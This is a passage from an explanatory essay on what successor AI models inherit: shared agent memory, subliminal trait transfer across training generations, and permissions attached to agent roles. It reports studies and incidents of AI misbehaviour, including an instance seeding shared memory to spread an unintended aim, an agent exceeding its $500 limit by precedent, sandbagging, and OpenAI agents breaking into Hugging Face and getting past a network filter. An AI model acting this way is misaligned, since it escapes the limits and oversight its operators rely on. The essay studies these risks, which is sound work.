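The researchers also restarted the simulation after exchanging two agents' memories and conversation histories. The authoritarian agent had stopped acting before the exchange. The ordinary agent that received its history also took no action on any platform for the next 24 hours, though it still had its own instructions.

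Alisch and colleagues used one model for all these exchanges, so they did not test whether a new model would inherit such behaviour. The same authoritarian agent also took part in all twenty exchanges they scored with personality tests. Their result still matters to an operator checking an agent after a replacement, because the standing instructions, even if unchanged, are only part of what may steer the new version.

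### Whether an unwanted aim could spread through memory

The records in these experiments were ordinary by-products of work or texts that researchers supplied. An agent might also write something to influence later agents. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* contains Alex Mallen's full argument about values that seek long-term influence. "Memetic" spread means that an idea spreads by being copied, as with a rumour.

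The argument concerns *instances*, the many copies of one model that a company runs at the same time.

1. A company lets its instances share a long-term memory, because they work better when they know what others have done.
2. In rare circumstances, one instance takes up an aim that the developer did not intend. The post imagines one that dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems.
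3. That instance writes something in the shared memory to make later instances care about the same thing.
4. Some of the instances that read it take up the aim, and they now have the same reason to pass it on.

Most faults would not spread this way. An instance that is careless with arithmetic has no reason to want later instances to be careless. But an instance whose aim depends on what happens months from now has a reason to pass that aim on, because it needs later instances to continue pursuing it.

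As an invented example, suppose 20 later instances read each such note, and one in ten adopts its aim and writes a note of its own. Each convert then produces two more, so starting from one convert, the tenth round has 1,024. If only one in 25 adopts the aim, each convert produces an average of 0.8 more, and the aim will almost certainly die out. The danger therefore depends on how many instances read each note and what share of them adopt its aim and pass it on.

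If the aim did spread, the developer's tests before release might have missed it, because it was still rare then and testers cannot easily recreate the notes that thousands of instances write over several months.

The post also describes how a company can respond. It can divide the memory into separate stores so that fewer instances read each note, or erase it periodically. It can keep the memory in plain text so that people can inspect it, and have another copy of the model, without access to the memory, monitor the agents. The company can also repeat its safety tests while the model is in use, and return the model to its state at release, since it was mostly well behaved then.

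Each measure has a drawback. A monitor without the memory may lack the context to interpret what it observes, and repeated tests take staff away from work on the next model. A note in plain English may still influence a model in ways a human reader would not notice. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example when the post appeared. It also expected research on countermeasures to be more productive once models made better use of long-term memory.

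A model with frozen weights keeps no habits from its work, so erasing an agent's notes, logs and code would remove whatever its instances had picked up since release, unless the company had already used those records to train a new version. Bakunin's followers would have achieved less by burning official documents, because the officials would have kept their habits.

A company that erased an agent's entire memory would lose knowledge of the work, including its suppliers, promises and unfinished orders. Choi and colleagues' smaller model lost about half its score when it received only summaries instead of a stronger model's complete history. Companies will therefore probably prefer to inspect and edit an agent's memory, although someone would have to recognise what is harmful.

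### Preserving the models themselves

A company can return to an earlier version of a model only if it has kept the weights. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and recording any preferences the model expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave largely neutral answers about its retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and to do more for users who had come to value a particular model.

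The preserved weights and interviews are an archive, which a new version does not inherit the way it inherits an agent's notes. The weights did not change after release, so they contain nothing that the model's instances learned from their work since then. An old version's interview reaches a new version only if someone puts it in the new version's input or training data. Preservation can still help researchers, who could give the same notes to the old and new versions and compare what each does with them.

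### From inherited habits to growing power

Power grows only if a new version takes over what the old one did and adds something that its own successor will keep. The experiments provide little evidence about this, because most of them changed models only once. Choi and colleagues ran a series with three changes, but they alternated between the same two models.

Judging by their shift measure, inherited habits alone would usually fade. A shift between 0 and 1 means that the new model ends up somewhere between its own habit and its predecessor's. Suppose that every later version, left to itself, would write queries of the same length, and that each change of model has a shift of 0.94. After ten changes, about 54 per cent of the first model's difference from that length would remain (0.94 to the tenth power). With a shift of 0.5, about 0.1 per cent would remain. The shift works like the share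 of knowledge that a shipyard keeps each month.

Not every shift was below 1, however. In the shopping task, the small Qwen wrote longer opening reasoning after inheriting the large model's history than either model wrote on its own, a shift of 1.62. If something similar happened at each replacement, the habit would grow. One replacement between two models is too little evidence to expect that growth to continue indefinitely, but it shows that a successor can go further than its predecessor.

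The studies also measured query length, accuracy and obedience to a written rule, which reveal little about whether an agent claims more authority over time. Choi and colleagues cite research by Menon and colleagues, which found that agents can start to drift from their assigned goals when given other models' records. This finding is more relevant, but an agent can drift from its goal without gaining any power.

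Suppose the office-supplies agent once spent $600 despite its $500 limit and noted that the order was urgent and no manager had objected. Its successor reads the note, spends $700, and adds its own note. The successor would be relying on acquiescence, as the president's lawyers do, but with an entry in a memory file in place of a legal opinion. This could happen even if no version wanted more money to spend.

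Researchers could test for this by running a sequence of model versions, each given its predecessors' notes, and comparing them with versions that start with blank notes. They would count how often each version went beyond its instructions and check whether it went further beyond them over time. They would have to observe what the versions did rather than ask them, since every model in Kang and colleagues' trials promised to follow the rules. The results may differ between models, as the effect of the records did in those trials. Even a version that read the old notes as permission could spend the money only if the company's payment system allowed it.

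## What a new AI model takes over by training on its predecessor's output

An operator can erase an agent's notes, but if a developer has already trained the next version on them, whatever that version learned stays in its weights and goes with it to every job. This complicates the fixed-weights argument. If a company trains version B on records of version A's work, A's actions will affect B's weights, even though A's own weights never changed. In a *lineage*, a chain of models in which each one's output helps to train the next, a habit can pass from version to version even if nobody keeps the agents' files.

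### How one model's output reaches the next one's training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of example answers and ratings to turn the model into an assistant. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on smaller datasets like these.

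An older model's output can enter training at either stage. A developer may have the older model write *synthetic data*, such as practice questions with worked answers, and train the new model on it. In *distillation*, a common way to build a smaller or cheaper model, a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers can also fine-tune a raw pretrained model on answers from a finished assistant built from that same model.

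Older models also give feedback. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier generations may write the candidate answers that people rank, or may rank the answers themselves. If an older model compares thousands of pairs of answers and tends to pick the longer one, the new model may learn to write at length, even without training on any text the older model wrote.

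A new model can learn from its predecessor without anyone deciding that it should, because people post the predecessor's output on the web and a developer later collects it with other training data. Repeated training on generated text can also make models worse. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) follows this effect over twelve generations.

### A preference passed on through numbers

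A model can learn an unwanted trait from its training data even after developers remove every example that shows it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, and called the effect *subliminal learning*.

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. They fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was. The student named the teacher's animal more often than did a comparison student trained on number sequences from a teacher with no such instruction. They found the same effect when they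 replaced the numbers with computer code or written reasoning, and when the teacher's trait was a tendency to give harmful answers.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and confirmed the main result. They also tried teachers that favoured particular actors or politicians. One student built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against 0.06 per cent for the comparison student. To test whether a filter could catch the signal, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

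The effect varied widely in the tests. It was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent from Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal. The training could also damage students in other ways. Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a proper answer to the question about animals only about half the time, down from 99 per cent.

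In most of these experiments, the teacher and student start from the same *base*, the trained model that the researchers then modify in different ways. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on only if the two shared a base or their bases behaved very similarly. A student can apparently pick up a trait from numbers only if it closely resembles the teacher, whereas a new clerk can learn from a stranger's files. Successive versions from one company may meet this condition, because developers can post-train the same pretrained model more than once.

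Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model works on a reply, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. The instruction to love owls shifts these activations in a fairly consistent direction, which the researchers estimated as

v = average of (activations with the owl instruction − activations with a neutral one)

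over the same set of number tasks. The shift makes the teacher name owls when someone asks about animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate those numbers develops a similar shift, and the preference for owls comes with it. In another model, a direction that favours owls would have different side effects on numbers, so the numbers would not teach that model the same thing.

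Blank and colleagues tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. Removing v while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in the trained student removed more than half of its new preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding v to Qwen's activations did not change its answers, and students did not pick up those preferences from numbers either.

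Other work suggests that the shared base matters less when the training data is ordinary language. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that natural-language data could pass a trait between models of different designs. They suspect that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to do this because their training data was numbers.

Students may also acquire traits the teacher did not have. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the output of teachers with various favourite colours, animals and cities, then measured how much more likely the students had become to give each possible answer. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 comparisons, the largest gain was for something other than the teacher's favourite. A developer who checks only for the teacher's known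 trait could therefore miss a related one.

Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). That is not a lot for a company that trains a model on synthetic data.

### An owl preference over ten generations

Cloud and colleagues trained one student per teacher, so they could not find out whether a trait would survive in the student's own students. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran the chain for ten generations:

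1. They took a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuned it on 90 examples in which the answer always named an owl. This was the teacher, or generation zero.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 number sequences. A filter kept only replies made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on the replies that passed, which gave generation one.
4. Generation one produced numbers for generation two in the same way, and so on up to generation ten.

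Only the teacher trained on text about owls. The researchers ran three such lineages. They asked each model 20 questions that had it choose an animal, posing each question three times, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. A person checked 340 of these judgments and agreed with all of them, so the count is a good measure of stated preference.

As an internal signal, they also measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction that the activations of owl-loving teachers had moved. For each lineage, they took that direction from the teachers of the other two lineages, so that no lineage was measured against its own teacher. The table gives averages for the three lineages, with the internal signal measured at one of the model's later layers.

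| Generation | Answers naming an owl | Internal signal, as a share of the teacher's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The original model did not name an owl in any of 300 answers, so 21.1 per cent is clearly a remnant. Both measures fell most at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, the internal signal fell more slowly than the share of answers naming an owl.

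The fading also slowed with each generation. A curve of the following form, called a power law, fitted the internal signal closely:

signal at generation k = signal at generation 1 × k^(−0.11)

Each doubling of the number of generations reduces the signal by about 7 per cent (a factor of 2^(−0.11), or about 0.93). Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations and used it to predict signals of 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575 for the next three. The measured values were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. If the curve continued to hold, the signal at generation 100 would still be 45 per cent as strong as the teacher's.

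How the rate of loss changes over generations matters more here than the size of any one loss. In the formula for forgetting in shipyards, an organisation loses the same share of its knowledge every month. The owl signal kept an average of 95.5 per cent per generation between generations one and five. At that constant rate, only about 1 per cent of generation one's signal would remain at generation 100, whereas the power law leaves about 60 per cent. But ten generations provide little data for predicting a hundred. The answers themselves were too noisy to show whether naming owls would fade to nothing or settle at some low level.

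Training had always included a standard instruction that identifies the model as Qwen. When Vo and colleagues tested generation ten without it, the model no longer named an owl in any of 180 answers, but the internal signal was still positive for every question. They also added the shift measured in a generation-ten student to the original model's activations, and the original model then named owls in 18.9 per cent of answers, even without the instruction. A company that tested the student only without that instruction would have concluded that the preference was gone.

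Someone using the internal test as a safeguard has to know what trait to look for. The researchers built the test from teacher models they had trained to love owls. A comparison direction with no owl content also gave positive readings, so a positive reading alone does not identify the trait.

The experiment used one small model and a harmless preference. Two of the three lineages were chosen because their teachers produced many usable number sequences. Eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point all named owls every time, but the share of their replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. In a separate lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, so few of its replies passed, and its students did not take up the preference. The decay rates therefore describe the three lineages and are not an estimate for a typical one. Every generation also started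 from a fresh copy of the same original model, and a company may not build its next version that way.

### Whether the effect depends on one training method

Most of the experiments with open models used a cheap method of fine-tuning called *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight table W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × B × A

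Here B and A are much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as W₀, r is their *rank*, and α sets the strength of the addition. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 have 64,000 together. The addition can change the model in only a few independent directions, so a change that helps it with numbers may also affect its responses about animals.

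Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a by-product of this restriction. They trained students at many ranks and found that transfer was usually strongest at a middle rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for owls. Transfer disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. It also depended on the students' instructions. One set of students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with a standing instruction that identified them as ChatGPT. These students mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that instruction, but in 0.9 per cent when the instruction identified them as Qwen. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for a trait to spread.

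Blank and colleagues also found that the preference passed on only under low-rank training (LoRA), but they interpret the effect as a real mechanism. Under full fine-tuning, students also learned the teacher's shift in activations, but more weakly and less consistently, and they did not take on its preference. Hidden influence is probably not limited to low-rank training, because *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) successfully predicted how a trace of the teacher's influence would persist in small image-recognition networks trained without LoRA.

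The two groups therefore agree on more than Nief and colleagues' title suggests. The evidence that a preference would pass on through unrelated data is weak for a company that distils a new model by adjusting all its weights, but stronger for a business that uses LoRA to customise an open model with another model's output. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's method and no longer offers the service for the models they used, so nobody can rerun those experiments to settle the question.

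### When a trait fades and when it grows

In Vo and colleagues' chains, each student started again from the original model and learned an imperfect copy of its predecessor's habit. No generation added anything, so a trait would not accumulate. An office, by contrast, gains power because its lawyers start from earlier opinions and stretch them to cover new cases.

Roe and colleagues tested whether repeatedly training models on their own output could make traits grow. The traits were visible in the text, unlike a preference for owls hidden in numbers, and included sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, and a mystical style the researchers called "bliss". Another model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first model they had given it to.

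When each round began with a fresh copy of the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. The word "idempotent" in the paper's title refers to this, since repeating an idempotent operation changes nothing further. In 270 runs where models learned from documents written by their predecessors, a trait grew in only 12. Small changes could also prevent growth. Superstitious optimism grew in one run when the first model had 24 training examples, but faded almost to zero when it had 26. The researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times, changing only the random choices in the later rounds, and the trait never grew again. When a trait did grow, the writing usually deteriorated, in one case into strings of lucky emojis.

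Roe and colleagues cite some contrary evidence from Wang and colleagues, who found that a political bias grew when GPT-2, an early and much weaker model, trained repeatedly on its own political documents.

Roe and colleagues then trained the model with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. The researchers also started each round from the latest model's weights. Superstitious optimism and bliss now grew across many settings, sometimes to the top of the scale. The answers mostly remained coherent, though sentences became much shorter. When they kept the preference method but went back to a fresh copy each round, the growth almost disappeared.

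Some invented numbers show why the starting point matters. Suppose the original model scores 20 for superstitious optimism and a modified one scores 50. If each later generation starts at 20 and training moves it 90 per cent of the way to its predecessor's score, the scores will be 47, 44.3 and 41.9, and will keep falling towards 20. If each generation instead starts with its predecessor's weights and training moves it 8 points further from the original, the scores will be 58, 66 and 74. Each model in the first series only copies its predecessor, while each model in the second keeps what it received and adds to it, as a president's lawyers do.

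When a company trains without restarts, the new version of a model has a new name but begins with the old version's weights, so the company has trained the old holder further rather than appointed a new one. Developers rarely explain in detail which of their versions start this way. Roe and colleagues note that companies often update a deployed model using fresh ratings from its users. If users consistently prefer agreeable answers, their ratings would push the model as the experiment did artificially. Roe and colleagues also suggest that sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, might grow if training rewarded caution.

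It is not known whether a hidden trait would also grow without restarts. Vo and colleagues propose testing this in future work, and Xu's results are a reason not to assume the answer. The optimizer, which adjusts a model's weights during training, keeps a running average of its recent adjustments. Xu copied this average from a run that had trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers into a matched run that had not. At first the second model behaved exactly as before, but its weights began to change differently as training continued on neutral data.

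The trace left by the teacher's numbers made owls more likely, less likely or neither, depending on the training that followed. Xu designed that later training to produce different results, but in 42 more ordinary continuations, the trace made owls more likely 29 times and less likely 13 times. A developer who continues an old training run without resetting the optimizer will keep such a trace, but can't tell from its size alone whether it will strengthen the preference.

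A commercial case fits the growth pattern better than the laboratory chains. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reported that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models had increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The main cause was the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a signal meant to reward good answers tended to give higher scores to those that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI found this in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder, and the habit then spread to the models' other styles.

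OpenAI explained that once a habit has been rewarded, later training can reinforce it elsewhere, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples or preference data. The company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Gizmodo reports that GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

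This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing old answers. But mentions of goblins became more common while something in training kept favouring them, the same condition under which the traits Roe and colleagues studied grew. The mentions were also easy to notice and filter, whereas a filter for creature words would not have stopped a preference passed on through numbers.

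Developers have some ways to limit what a new model inherits. Roe and colleagues recommend restricting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, and returning to the original model between rounds. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that penalises a student model for moving far from its starting point early in training, then relaxes the penalty. The method greatly reduced hidden transfer while keeping much of what the student was supposed to learn. The experiments also showed that a trait can strengthen and then weaken during training, so a test at the end may miss it.

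### Models that help to shape their successors

Developers sometimes use an older model's judgments to shape its successor. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a training method called constitutional AI, which starts from a short list of written principles. A model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the results. A model then chooses which of two answers fits the principles better, and those choices guide further training. People write the principles, but the model's judgments determine what they mean in thousands of cases. Officials have a similar influence over an unclear statute when courts defer to their reading of it.

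Models can also comment on the principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. According to the document, the company asks current Claude models for feedback on it and hopes to develop more formal ways of doing so. Like the interviews with retiring models, this feedback is only advice, but it reaches the people who decide what the next version will be like.

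Such advice could produce the accumulation that the owl chains lacked. Suppose a model suggests that the principles should give models slightly more room to refuse instructions, and the company agrees. The next version trains on the revised principles, treats the extra room as normal, and suggests a little more. These changes would add up without anything being hidden in sequences of numbers. Researchers do not seem to have published a test of whether a model's comments move in one direction over successive versions.

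The constitution acknowledges part of this problem. Claude trains on the document, so Anthropic does not treat Claude's approval as strong evidence that the document is right. A model that had never trained on the principles could give a more independent opinion, though it would have tendencies of its own.

Written principles are the easiest route to examine, because they are in ordinary language and a reader can compare editions and ask who proposed each change. The influence of a model that ranks answers is harder to trace, because its preferences are spread over thousands of small choices. Models also write some of the code used to train and test their successors. A mistake in that code could affect the next version without appearing in its training data, so a filter on that data would not catch it.

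## What stays with an AI system's role when the model is replaced

Suppose the company with the office-supplies agent replaces the model again, but this time deletes the agent's notes and picks a model whose developer used none of the old version's output in training. On its first morning, the new version can still spend up to $500 without approval, because the payment system attaches that limit to the agent's account. The same passwords still work on the suppliers' websites. The manager, who stopped checking the agent's orders in March, is still not checking them in July.

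Spending limits, passwords and habits like these belong to the role, and so do many contracts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a subscription that gives companies access to "eligible current models", so a change of model needs no new contract. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October 2026, OpenAI let members of business workspaces use it within their existing seats, permissions and usage limits.

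Some of these roles now exist formally. Since August 2026, companies have been able to create service accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that belong to no person, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). An administrator gives the account its roles and access tokens, and scheduled jobs run under it. The account has the same access whichever model does the work, much as American drug law grants powers to "the Secretary", whoever holds that office.

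### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three tiers, called Sol, Terra and Luna. On 31 July it announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex a month later for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, and named Terra as the replacement.

1. OpenAI told users to update every place that named the old model. It listed workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks.
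2. For many users, the update was a single line. OpenAI's *Codex Models* explains that the model is one entry in a settings file, and that Codex uses a recommended model if the entry is missing. The same file can hold profiles, which Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.6 Migration Playbook*, recommends for sending each task to a suitable model. A profile can combine the choice of model with rules on what the agent may do without asking.
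3. On 31 August, GPT-5.4 stopped working in Codex for these users. A nightly task that now named Terra would run at the same hour, on the same code and with the same logins.

The weights and the price changed, and probably much of the model's behavior did too. The rest of the file stayed the same unless someone edited it. In its notice, OpenAI told users where to look for the old model's name but did not ask them to reconsider what each task was allowed to do. Developers who connected to Codex with an API key, a password that lets software use OpenAI's models, could keep GPT-5.4.

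In ChatGPT's chat window, users choose a level of reasoning, such as Medium or High, and on eligible plans those options switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol without users having to do anything. One customer complained on OpenAI's forum of having been moved without warning to the most expensive model (ShaggyBeats, in *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*). Users who select "Latest" in effect accept every successor in advance. In October, OpenAI moved them to GPT-6, while people who had explicitly chosen GPT-5.6 Sol kept it.

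When a model retires, existing conversations may also continue with a newer one, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The newer model can then imitate its predecessor's replies.

### How often people let an agent act without asking

People also widen an agent's role while one model holds it. The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

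Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for some users, but the data cannot show how closely anyone was watching. The study also covered only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February was using the tool about five times a day. These heavy users may have trusted it more than most people would from the start, in which case part of the increase comes from who kept using the product.

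Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent). Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not check the underlying data by hand.

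According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule by June that let Claude Code run some commands without asking for approval each time. Some of these rules allowed any command, and far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. When Claude Code asked for permission, users approved 97 per cent of its requests.

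A high approval rate could mean only that most requests were harmless. To test this, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew nothing of their own was at stake, so people may be more careful on real projects.

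### Precedent or better models

An agent's role may widen through precedent, when people allow an action because it went well last time. It may also widen because better models deserve more freedom. Both can be true, but precedent is the greater concern when a model changes, because one version's good record is weaker evidence about the next version than about itself.

Some of Anthropic's data suggest that precedent carries over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code (those at the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release if capability were the only cause. The company suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. However,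 only about one turn in a thousand ran this long. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

The testers' falling attention is stronger evidence that people relax for reasons unrelated to the model, because their agent did not improve between its first request and its fiftieth. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

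Figures from Anthropic's own staff are easier to explain by better models than by staff intervening less without good reason. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If staff had stepped back without good reason, failures would probably have increased. But staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

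The steepest reported increase is in Anthropic's index of how far it has automated its own AI research. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic designed the measure and used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have reason to want people to rate a sample of it. The index also cannot separate the two explanations, because between February and August Anthropic released new models while its staff gained six months' practice in delegating to them.

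Developers probably have the data for better tests. They could compare people who started using an agent just before a new version arrived with people who started just after. Neither group has a history with the agent, so if the second group grants it more freedom from the beginning, the likely reason is the model or its reputation. To test for precedent, developers could look at people who switch to a cheaper and weaker model. If these people leave their standing permissions unchanged, better capability cannot be the reason. Trust that rests on evidence should fall after a serious mistake, so developers could also check what people do when an agent makes one. In an experiment, they could clear the standing rules of randomly chosen users when a new version arrives and see which rules those users restore.

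### Influence that passes through ordinary reliance

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this concern from single users to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose most of their influence over the world without any AI system seizing power. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and protest. They also do so because they cannot run without human work. An employer needs staff who could leave, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse.
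2. AI systems become a cheaper or better substitute for that work. Each company or ministry has its own reason to use them, and those that hold back fall behind.
3. Institutions then depend less on people, so they have less reason to respond to them.
4. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in another. For example, companies that earn their money through AI can spend it on influencing the law.

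This argument, like the institutional reply to the fixed-weights argument, does not depend on any model wanting power. It is mainly theoretical, and nobody has measured how much influence has moved in this way.

One objection is that AI systems that follow instructions pass power to their owners. The danger would then be a small group of very powerful people, an old political problem with some known remedies. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition constrains owners too. An owner who keeps overruling a system with better judgment than hers will lose business to one who doesn't, so she may keep a formal power that she can rarely use without harming her business. Her position would be something like that of the British monarch, who can still legally refuse a bill but in practice doesn't.

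Another objection is that people can take back what they delegate, as Claude Code's users do when they interrupt it. This holds as long as someone has the time and skill to check the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was producing so much code. A company in that position can review less, slow down, or hand some of the reviewing to another model.

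Anthropic has done something like the last of these for permissions. On 14 August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate automated check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. If that figure holds outside the study, the check protects people better than requiring their approval, because they were making those decisions badly.

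That is a good reply to anyone who treats all delegation as a loss. It also illustrates the argument, because each step is sensible by itself, as each approval was for the court in Howell and colleagues' model. The company that sells the agent now also supplies the check on it, and produced or commissioned most of the evidence that the check works. People keep some say, because Anthropic returns the decisions to the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The check also never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

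### Cases in which OpenAI cut its agents' reach

A developer can also reduce what its agents may do, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and then moved to contain them. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

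On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, then announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

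These cases are evidence that an AI system's reach does not always grow. The shelving is the most relevant here because OpenAI refused to give a role to a successor that had failed a test of whether it would respect the role's limits.

The cuts were limited too. They mostly affected training, testing and an unreleased model, and OpenAI decided when each would end, so they may be as temporary as Levi's limits on the FBI. Customers probably noticed little. A day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI began releasing its smaller sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol, in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks.

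Governments can also intervene when a new version is released. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June, the US government asked it to limit initial access to a small group of partners whose identities the government knew. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term rule.

### Expiry dates and renewed permission

Human institutions limit inherited power with fixed terms, which end unless renewed, and occasionally with inquiries such as *quo warranto*, which require a holder to show where a right came from. AI systems have partial counterparts to both.

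Since 10 September 2026, OpenAI has let developers set an expiry date when they create an API key for a project, and administrators can cap how long new keys last. The cap does not apply to older keys, which recalls Edward I's compromise with his lords. Administrators can also limit how long an agent keeps its approval to use a particular website. But these limits are based on time rather than on when the model is replaced, so a key created the day before a new version arrives would work for that version until the key expired.

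Administrators must approve access again for some new model versions. GPT-6 Astra is off by default for companies, even those that had chosen to accept new models early, and it does not turn on automatically after two weeks. Administrators also had to enable GPT-6.1 Sol. But once an administrator approves a model, it works within the tool connections and permissions that the company set up for earlier models.

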